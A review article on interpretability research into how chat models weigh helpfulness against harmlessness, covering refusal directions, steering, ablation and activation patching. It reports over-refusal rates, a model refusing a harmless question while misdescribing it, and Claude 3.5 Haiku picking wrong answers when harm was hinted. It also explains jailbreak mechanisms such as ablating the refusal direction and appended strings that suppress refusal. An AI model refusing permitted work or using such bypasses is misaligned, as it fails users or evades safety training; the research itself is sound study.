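# What happens inside a language model when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

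## The conflict, and the tools for looking inside a model

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help users and to avoid causing harm. The same answer usually serves both aims, but on borderline requests the two seem to conflict. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have tried to find the internal processes that determine the reply in such cases. In one familiar account, the model has two competing drives and the stronger one wins. Rival accounts describe refusal as a sequence of stages, place the model's values on a single scale of priority, or attribute refusal to many separate mechanisms.

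In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) give the example of a user who has a wasp nest above the front door and asks the model, "Walk me through knocking it down myself tonight." A helpful answer gives the steps, but it may also send the user up a ladder in the dark towards the wasps. If the model declines and recommends a pest controller, its advice won't lead to a fall, but the user still has the nest.

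Che and Wu sharpened the conflict by placing one of two opposite instructions before the same request. They told the model either to guard against injury or damage, even if the answer became less complete, or to give the fully useful answer, even at some risk. A second language model then scored each reply from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The two scores are independent, so a reply with clear steps and sensible precautions can do well on both, and the difference between them shows which value the reply served better. Without either instruction, replies to requests of this kind from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored on average only 2.9 points higher on harmlessness than on helpfulness. A model could produce that average by compromising every time or by answering half the requests in full and refusing the rest, and these two behaviours would need quite different explanations.

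It also isn't obvious that the model should refuse the wasp nest request at all. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that when a person chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, the model can express concern but should respect the choice. It adds that an unhelpful reply isn't automatically safe. By that standard, a flat refusal here is a mistake with its own downsides.

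### Two aims, two ways to fail

Models usually learn both aims from human preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and at each step saw two possible replies. Some asked for help with a task and picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers used these choices to train preference models (a kind of reward model), which score a reply roughly as a human judge would. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring replies more likely.

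The two sets of choices conflict so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. For the wasp request, a preference model trained only on helpfulness might always prefer the ladder instructions, while one trained only on harmlessness might always prefer the refusal. Preference models trained on a mixture learned both sets of preferences, and larger models handled the conflict better, though *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still finds tension inside a reward model trained on both.

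An assistant trained this way can fail by harmful compliance, which means giving help it should have withheld, or by over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Reducing one failure sometimes increases the other, but not always. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models by several methods, then tested them on disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies cut the success rate of the disguised harmful requests from 59.1% to 3.4% but raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 31.6%. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 47.8% of the disguised harmful requests and refused 59.6% of the harmless ones after plain training on example replies, compared with 21.8% and 34.4% after the pair-based method. A change in overall caution cannot explain an improvement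 on both measures, so the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart must also matter.

The wording of a request can also affect whether a model helps or refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the phrasing sounded a little more suspicious. They attribute the difference to refusal training, which rewards a model for sorting requests by apparent intent and gives it little guidance on which content is dangerous.

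### Reading and changing activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks called MLPs process what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. When the model reaches the end of the wasp request, the logits for "Sure" and "Sorry" already show how the reply is likely to begin.

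Researchers call the numbers inside a running model its activations, and many of them suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

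$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

where $x(t)$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position when the model reads prompt $t$. Dividing $r$ by its own length gives a unit vector $\hat r$. The product $\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$ then measures how far any new activation, say the one for the wasp request, lies towards the harmful side. This difference in means is only as specific as the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts also happen to be ruder or more technical, the direction absorbs rudeness and technicality. Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate for each layer and position and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in separate validation prompts, which they call the refusal direction.

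A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for this conflict, a researcher would collect many borderline requests, record the activations at the last token of each, note which value the eventual reply favoured, and train the classifier to predict that value from the activations. Che and Wu's priority margin, a number that predicts which of two conflicting values an answer will favour, comes from such a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since a model may encode the danger of ladders in a part of its activations that has no influence on refusal. The probe may also be detecting little more than vocabulary, which is why Che and Wu compared theirs with a classifier that was given only the text.

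Steering gives more direct evidence about causes, because it changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually add a multiple of the direction, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha r$. A positive $\alpha$ along the refusal direction should make the model more likely to refuse the wasp request, and a negative one less likely. Che and Wu instead clamp the activation, replacing $x$ with $x + (\alpha - u^{\mathsf T}x)u$ for a unit direction $u$, so that its reading along $u$ becomes exactly $\alpha$. Adding shifts the reading for every request by the same amount, so the wasp nest still reads as more dangerous than a doormat, whereas clamping gives both the same reading.

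Ablation removes something to see what changes. To remove a direction, the researcher projects it out:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$$

The term $\hat r^{\mathsf T}x$ is the activation's length along the direction, and subtracting that much of $\hat r$ leaves a vector with no component in that direction. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token so that no later layer can restore the direction. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron or attention head, but if nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret because other components may compensate. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happened in one version of Gemma-2-9B, where steering one influential attention head barely reduced harmful compliance.

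Steering a model strongly enough may disturb it whatever the direction, so a steering result needs a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector in place of the chosen one. Che and Wu steered Qwen2.5-7B up and then down along various directions and measured the gap between the resulting replies. Across eight pairs of conflicting values, the average gap was 59.0 points for directions fitted to the pair being tested, 42.8 for directions assembled from other pairs, and 3.2 for random directions. The contrast with random directions is convincing on average, but Che and Wu used only one random direction per pair in that comparison, and they report that individual random directions can cause large changes.

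Activation patching borrows from a second request instead of using a fixed vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the wasp nest they might go as follows. In the clean run the model reads the original request, and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run it reads the same sentence with "paper lantern" in place of "wasp nest". In the patched run it reads the lantern request again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved value from the wasp run. If the model now starts to refuse help with a lantern, that component carries something that matters for refusal. The usual score is

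$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is a logit difference, here the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Suppose it is 2 on the wasp request, −6 on the lantern request and 0 after patching. The effect is then (0 + 6)/(2 + 6) = 0.75: the one component restores three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it restored everything. Repeating this for every head and MLP helps to map a circuit, the set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

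According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Nguyen and colleagues use the same ratio for refusal but copy from harmless prompts into harmful ones, so they are testing necessity. Zhang and Nanda warn that corrupting the prompt with random noise instead of a similar word can put the model in a state it never normally enters. In a test of factual recall, noise produced peaks two to five times higher than word swaps did. They also warn that researchers who score by probability instead of logit difference can overlook components that work against the answer. That would be a serious problem for a study of conflict, because a theory of competing drives predicts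 components that push in opposite directions.

All these methods require a researcher to guess in advance what to contrast, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few units in a very large set. Each unit, or feature, has its own direction, and researchers name it based on the texts that activate it. For the wasp request, they might hope to find separate features for insects, household repairs and the risk of injury. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Yeo and colleagues that used SAEs to separate harmfulness from refusal. The names are still guesses, so researchers have to test a feature called "risk of injury" with steering and ablation, as they would any other direction.

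### What literal competition would require

With these tools the phrase "competing drives" can have a definite meaning. Four things would have to be true of the wasp request:

1. The model has a separate internal signal for each side, one that grows with the value of helping and one that grows with the risk of harm.
2. Both signals are active on this one request.
3. Each signal can move on its own. Steering the help signal upwards leaves the harm signal where it was, and the reverse.
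4. Their relative strength sets the outcome, so that enough help outweighs a given amount of harm.

Probes and SAE features bear on the first two conditions. The last two require interventions.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a much simpler conflict in *Competition of Mechanisms*, which shows what such evidence can look like. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact (Apple) or copy the false statement (Google), and across 10,000 such prompts it favoured the copied word 96% of the time. They then converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. The logits for both words rose together, from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the copied word's logit was clearly higher after the fifth layer. Increasing a few attention values substantially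 strengthened the factual answer.

So both signals were present on the same prompt, and an intervention shifted the balance between them. The case still fits the four conditions imperfectly. The attention heads on the factual side worked mainly by suppressing the copied word and hardly promoted the true one, so they look more like a restraint on the copying signal than a rival to it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) re-examined these heads and found that they suppress copying even when the copied statement is true, so they may reduce repetition in general rather than favour the truth. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with the wasp nest example, where a general tendency to avoid step-by-step instructions would look much like a harm signal until someone tested it on a recipe.

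### A contest and a gate

The fourth condition, that the model weighs the help signal against the harm signal, is the easiest to take for granted. A model could have both signals, active and movable, and still not weigh them. If it uses a contest, the signals count against each other and the larger one determines the response. It could instead use a gate, refusing whenever the harm signal passes a threshold, however strong the help signal is.

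Developers have built both ideas into training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a gate. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and used the safety score alone whenever the prompt was tagged for risky content or the safety score fell below 0.15. Askell and colleagues ask for something closer to a contest on most matters, with benefits and drawbacks weighed together, but they reserve a short list of hard constraints, such as serious help with mass-casualty weapons, that act "like boundaries or filters". Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores, so the reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ safety, each between 0 and 1. With invented scores for the wasp request, bare instructions might earn 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and instructions with proper precautions 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In the middle of the range the two scores trade off,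 as in a contest, but a safety score of zero makes the reward zero, as in a gate. None of these rules settles what happens inside the trained model. A reward model scores only the replies, so a model trained under Meta's gate might have learned an internal contest that earned much the same scores.

A toy example, again with invented numbers, shows how to tell the two models apart. The wasp request produces a help signal of 3 and a harm signal of 2. The user then adds that this is the only door to the house, which raises help to 5, and that they are allergic to stings, which raises harm to 4. The contest model still answers, because it answers when help exceeds harm, but the gate model now refuses, because it refuses when harm exceeds 3.

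| Help | Harm | Help minus harm | Contest model | Gate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +1 | answers | answers |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | answers | refuses |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | refuses | refuses |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | refuses | answers |

Changing the help signal alone can distinguish the contest model from the gate model. Suppose both models refuse a request with help at 3 and harm at 4. If help is steered up to 5 while a probe confirms that harm stays at 4, the contest model answers and the gate model still refuses. Lowering help provides a second test. With harm at 2, reducing help from 3 to 1 makes the contest model refuse, while the gate model still answers. Finding a strong help signal on a refused request doesn't distinguish the models, because a gate can block the answer while leaving that signal fully active.

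In a real experiment, a contest could look like a gate if the increase in help is too small. For example, a contest that gives harm three times the weight of help would still refuse at help 5 and harm 4, and would only comply once help passed 12. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring the logit difference between refusing and complying as well as the final answer. This difference should shift a little with every increase in help in a contest, long before the answer flips, but should stay the same in a strict gate.

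Steering along a single refusal direction cannot distinguish the contest model, which refuses when harm exceeds help, from the gate model, which refuses when harm exceeds 3. Suppose that the harmful prompts used to find the direction average help 2 and harm 5, and the harmless prompts average help 5 and harm 2. The difference in means is −3 for help and +3 for harm, so the direction measures harm minus help. A request with help 3 and harm 2 then gets the same reading as one with help 5 and harm 4, although the gate model answers the first and refuses the second. Steering along this direction also lowers help and raises harm together. Starting from help 3 and harm 2, a push of two units each way gives help 1 and harm 4, and both models refuse. If the two sets of prompts had matched in help, the direction would have measured only harm, and steering along it would not have tested the help signal.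 Distinguishing the two models requires a second direction, found by comparing requests that are equally dangerous but differ in how much the user needs an answer.

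## The view that two trained objectives compete

The idea that helpfulness and harmlessness compete inside a model comes from the way developers train it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the idea its best-known form. They wanted to explain why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, despite extensive safety training, still answered some requests they were meant to refuse.

They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They wrote that a chat model is trained for language modelling (predicting text), instruction following and safety, and that these objectives compete when a prompt makes refusing score poorly on the first two. Mismatched generalization occurs when the model's general training lets it understand an input that its safety training never covered, so it answers without any safety consideration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)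 gives a current example, safeguards that fail when the prompt is in a language uncommon in the training data.

The two failures look the same from the outside because the model answers in both cases, but they should differ internally. If objectives compete, the model represents the harm, but something else outweighs it. If safety training has failed to generalize, the model has little or no internal signal of harm.

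Wei and colleagues tested whether the two objectives compete by comparing prompts that added an instruction that clashed with refusing to prompts that added a similar instruction that did not. In one pair, GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests when given the clashing instruction and 6% when given the other. In a second pair, the rates were 25% and 0%. Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests under one of the clashing instructions and 16% under the other. These models are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues called their confirmation indirect because they could see only the replies.

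Their argument about scale has aged better. They held that larger models would not remove the competition, because developers write it into the training objective. They pointed to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 was based, whose reinforcement learning maximizes roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

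Here $r$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the same model before reinforcement learning. The KL term measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_0$, so it penalizes a refusal that $\pi_0$ would hardly ever have written, even if the refusal earns a high score. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Safety is always one part of a sum, however large the model. But as with Meta's gate, we can't infer from the training rule what the trained model does internally.

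### Reward models trained on one aim or both

The most direct way to look for two objectives is to train some models on each alone and others on both. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova did this with 54 reward models. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Each learned from the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected: the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part or the two together, with three random seeds for each. Training minimized

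$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(p,y^{+}) - r(p,y^{-})\big)\right]$$

where $y^{+}$ is the reply to prompt $p$ that people preferred, $y^{-}$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability.

The three kinds of reward model performed very differently on XSTest, a set of requests that should be refused and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The percentages show how often each kind scored the better reply higher.

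| Trained on | Requests that deserve refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Training on both gave a compromise that was worse than the better specialist in each column.

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one unit in an MLP block, and they scored neuron $j$ in layer $l$ by its average activation on the relevant data:

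$$s_j^l(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[a_j^l(x)\right]$$

The researchers scored the neurons in a helpfulness model on helpfulness data and labeled the top tenth its helpfulness neurons. They found harmlessness neurons the same way. A high score shows only that a neuron is active on such text, so the argument depends on the ablations. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered accuracy more than setting randomly chosen neurons to zero, except in GPT-2 Large, where accuracy hardly changed.

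Without their harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness models lost 12 points on average on harmlessness tasks and improved slightly on helpfulness tasks. Without their helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that each set of neurons supports its own aim and inhibits the other.

That conclusion is stronger than most of the data allow. If a model picks the right reply of two only 6% of the time, anything that blurs its scores will move its accuracy towards 50% and look like an improvement. The same blurring will lower an accuracy of 99%. Tanwar and Atanasova did find that ablation squeezed the scores together around zero. But ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness version of GPT-2 Medium raised its accuracy on the harmless XSTest requests from 6% to 71%, and blurring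 can't explain a rise so far above 50%.

The two sets of neurons also turned out to be partly the same. Tanwar and Atanasova divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either and got about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, a high figure for chance, presumably because the chosen neurons crowd into the late layers. They then removed each group from the models trained on both aims:

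| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both sets | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness set only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness set only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, but by how much is uncertain. If two sets of equal size overlap by 50% on this measure, the shared group is twice as large as what remains of either set, and removing more neurons should do more damage. (The paper also puts the shared neurons at under 5% of the total, which would make the groups about equal.)

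The 1.2-point loss also averages opposite effects. Removing the harmlessness-only neurons raised accuracy by 6.2 and 9.7 points on two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and lowered it by 1.7 to 5.9 points on the six sets that call for refusal. So these neurons do make refusal more likely, as a separate harm signal would.

In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model into the mixed model, a method called patching. If these neurons hold something both aims depend on, such as an understanding of the request, the two patches should change the mixed model in the same direction. If the two aims require different values from the same neurons, the patches should push it in opposite directions. Each task scored +1 for agreement, −1 for opposition and 0 for no effect. On harmlessness tasks the shared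 neurons averaged −0.5, against +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks they averaged −0.04, against 0.09 for random neurons, which is no real difference. The score ignores the size of each change, so a trivial change counts as much as a large one.

On harmlessness tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness training seem to push the same neurons toward different values. This is good evidence that the objectives compete during training, but weaker evidence that they compete when the finished model reads a request, because a shared neuron takes only one value at each token. In the wasp nest example, the two objectives would have pushed that value in different directions during training, and the reward model would now apply the result. Competition in the finished model would require two signals that can vary separately, and the best candidates for a separate signal, the harmlessness-only neurons,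 had only modest effects.

### From reward models to chat models

A chat model writes its reply token by token, and it may learn its preferences in a quite different form from a reward model. Model size may also affect how much joint training lowers performance. On held-out comparisons of the kind each model was trained on, the mixed SmolLM2 model scored below the average of the two specialists by 6.0 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in the GPT-2 models, where it was 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from smallest to largest.

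Training on both objectives might therefore barely reduce the average performance of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The tension would disappear last on borderline requests, however. The largest mixed SmolLM2 model preferred the right reply for 98% of the XSTest requests that should be refused, but for only 68% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. The corresponding helpfulness-only model preferred the right reply for 96% of those harmless requests.

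Similar neurons exist in models that write replies. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and other models trained on different sets of preferences. The neurons most important for safety and for helpfulness correlated strongly with each other, and much less with those for other preferences. The researchers then copied activations on the shared neurons from helpfulness-trained models into safety-trained ones. In the first of three comparisons, helpfulness rose by 9.3 points and the measure of unsafe output rose by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made output 12.9 points safer and 3.5 points less helpful. The other two comparisons showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller changes. The conflict over shared neurons is therefore probably not limited to reward models. As evidence for a contest, though, this result has the same weakness, because it shows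 the shared neurons set differently in two separate models.

Better evidence that objectives compete within one model comes from Anthropic. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model still had information about which answer was correct.

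The failure came in the attention heads that select an answer. An attention head decides how much to read from an earlier token by computing a score from the vector $x$ at the current token and the vector $y$ at the earlier one. If each vector is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j g_j$, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

$$x^{\mathsf T} W y = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, f_i^{\mathsf T} W g_j$$

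where $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Goel and colleagues found a large positive term between a feature for needing to choose an option and the feature for correct answers. They also found a negative term between a feature they call "refuse-and-redirect" and features that detect harm, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The two terms add up in the same score. When the negative one is large enough, the head reads the wrong option and passes it on.

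Steering the refuse-and-redirect feature downwards restored accuracy to 93%. Making the wrong option seem more harmful restored it to 81%, but making the right option seem less harmful did not reliably help. Before chat training, the model answered every question correctly with or without the added statement, so chat training must have created this mechanism or connected it to multiple-choice questions.

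This result comes close to meeting the four conditions for literal competition. Two signals are active on the same question, and researchers can change at least the refusal signal. But Goel and colleagues didn't test whether a stronger call for an answer could overcome the same amount of harm, which would distinguish competition from a gate. They also presented the work as preliminary, and picking option A or B is a small part of being helpful.

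Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found the opposite outcome in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, where a required answer format suppressed refusal. The models almost never refused hazardous questions in that format, even ones they mostly refused as open questions. In Llama, ablating ten attention heads that promote the formatted answer cut its probability from about 0.77 to 0.65, while the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. Epifantsev and colleagues call this direct evidence of competition. But token probabilities add up to 1, so a drop in the answer's probability had to raise the probability of other tokens, and the refusal token gained only about a third of what the answer lost. The effect was even weaker in Qwen.

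### Instructions that have nothing to do with harm

It is odd that a request for an answer format would compete with harmlessness, because the user may want the format but it doesn't make the content any more useful. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extends this point to neutral instructions more generally. It found that models of several types and sizes refused harmful requests less often when such instructions were added.

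They describe this as a conflict of priorities between following instructions and staying safe. If so, safety competes with instruction-following rather than with helpfulness in the ordinary sense. In the wasp example, a model that weighed the value of helping against the risk of harm would have more reason to help because the user needs a usable front door, but a request about the layout of the reply would make no difference.

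Wei and colleagues had already seen that many unrelated instructions together reduce refusal. They attributed this to mismatched generalization rather than competition, because they thought safety training had rarely included such prompts. The workshop paper has some evidence to decide between the two explanations, from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers computed difference-in-means vectors for refusal, harm and instructions, and found that the neutral instructions shifted the directions in activation space associated with refusing.

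Adding a refusal vector made from prompts without the extra instructions was not enough to restore refusal when those instructions were present. This counts in favour of mismatched generalization, because strengthening the refusal signal should have worked if the instructions had merely outweighed it. The old vector seems to have pointed the wrong way for the new prompts. However, vectors that related to the instructions and not to refusal did restore it. A supporter of competing objectives could reply that these vectors worked by weakening the influence of the instructions. Both explanations may also be partly right, if the instructions draw on the same activations that the model uses to represent harm and so distort the harm signal before any weighing takes place.

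### The pressure to finish a sentence

Wei and colleagues also counted language modelling among the competing objectives, and Anthropic later observed something similar. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a disguised request for dangerous information, then refused in its next sentence (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They used attribution graphs, built from an approximate copy of the model, to trace how features influence one another and the next token.

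Only the second of the reply's two stages looks like competition. In the first stage, the model had not yet pieced together what the user was asking for, and the features for harmful requests, which normally lead to features for refusal, were only weakly active. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for the dangerous request at that point, the model could refuse at once. So it started to comply because the harm signal was largely missing, which is closer to mismatched generalization than to competition.

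Once the model had restated the request in its own words, the relevant features became strongly active. Lindsey and colleagues describe "two competing tendencies" at this stage, one to refuse and one to complete the explanation. The model had about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. A little further into the sentence, it almost always finished the sentence or clause before refusing. The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence, together with the features for harmful requests, produced the switch to refusing.

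The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The model mostly refused directly when the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, but it kept complying when they let attention change as well. Much of the effect must pass through attention, which the graphs don't explain. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs give a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

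Even if the pressure is real, it is doubtful that it counts as helpfulness or a tendency to please, because it doesn't only prolong harmful answers like the one above. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found the same pressure prolonging a refusal. An unusual wording led Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse a harmless safety question, and the refusal wrongly described what the user had asked for. After its opening words, the sentence had to name something the model would refuse to do, so the model named a harmful act that fitted. When Chen and Lindsey suppressed the features for refusing, the model named the harmless topic instead. They present this as an early result, and they did not explain most of what triggered the refusal.

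The pressure to continue what a reply has already begun can extend a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal equally well, so it doesn't consistently promote either helpfulness or harmlessness. It can even work against the user's explicit wishes. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) built conversations where this could happen. The user asks for one kind of behaviour, while a series of earlier assistant replies, written by the researchers, demonstrates another. Continuing the pattern and helping the user then require different replies, so an experimenter can measure them separately.

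A researcher could apply the same approach to the wasp request by writing the start of the model's reply. If an opening such as "First, wait until" makes full instructions more likely, and "I'd advise against" makes a refusal more likely by about as much, the test has measured how consistently the model follows its opening. To measure how much weight the model gives to helping, the researcher would have to keep the opening fixed and vary how badly the user needs the door.

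## The view that refusal is a sequence of stages

Some researchers describe refusal as a sequence of stages. In their account, a chat model answers by default. It refuses only if it detects harm in the request, writes a refusal signal into the residual stream and then turns that signal into words such as "I'm sorry". They attribute harmful answers to a failure at one of these steps rather than to helpfulness overriding harmlessness.

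*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) locates the stages by depth. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse. The middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across the tokens. If the signal is strong enough, the later layers produce a refusal. This process acts as a gate that can fail at several points. In the wasp nest example, this account predicts that the user's need for a front door matters only if it makes the request look less dangerous. A user who explains that this is the only door should get the same answer as one who doesn't.

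### One direction in thirteen models

The account grew out of the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers chose each model's direction from a set of candidates using 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out prompts, and favoured the ones that otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

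They then tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by removing it. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. To test whether it was sufficient, the researchers added the vector at one layer while the models read 100 harmless requests, which they then began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, answering that yoga "can be dangerous". Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics, so the drop in refusals did not come from general damage to the models.

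Calling this direction "necessary" is slightly too strong, however, because something else can still prevent a harmful answer. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but to only 22.6% with it.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, and they note that it could represent harm or danger instead. The yoga reply fits that reading, since the model gave danger as its reason. Later work found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Both tests rely on a single direction, so they can't show whether the model uses a gate or a contest.

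A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to that question. The researchers took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string of text that made the model comply. With the string, the reading along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added string. The model therefore seems to have complied because it never wrote the refusal signal, rather than because something else outweighed it, though the evidence comes from one string and one very small model.

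### How particular dangers lead to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first stage in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the two together, because they produce a toxic gas. Its attribution graph showed a chain. Features for the dangers of mixing the two chemicals activated features for harmful requests in general, which activated features for refusing, which in turn made "I" the likely first word of the reply. (Claude's refusals usually began with "I apologize".)

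The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time:

- Without the features for the dangers of the mixture, the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning.
- Without the features for harmful requests, it wrote something closer to a public safety notice about not mixing the two.
- Without the features that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant, it also gave a warning straight away.

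The first result is what we would expect from a sequence, since removing an early step stopped the later ones. The other two are more surprising because they show that the model had a second safe reply available, a warning, which the refusal and assistant features normally inhibit. If the model simply answered whenever the refusal signal was absent, it would have written the advertisement in all three cases. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training towards a standard refusal produced this inhibition. The inhibition could matter for borderline requests, where a warning is often the better reply. If the wasp request triggered the same features, the refusal would suppress the advice to wait for daylight and stay off the ladder.

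The same structure appeared beyond this one prompt. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, feed into the general features for harmful requests, which feed into refusal. The features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mostly to chat transcripts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm when it first learns to predict text, and that later training connects them to each other and to refusal.

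*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives evidence for this from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with released versions from many points in its training. The paper compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Before chat training, the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction found after chat training. That is about twice what chance would allow, so chat training built the refusal direction largely from scratch. The model's representation of moral content had formed before chat training. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged.

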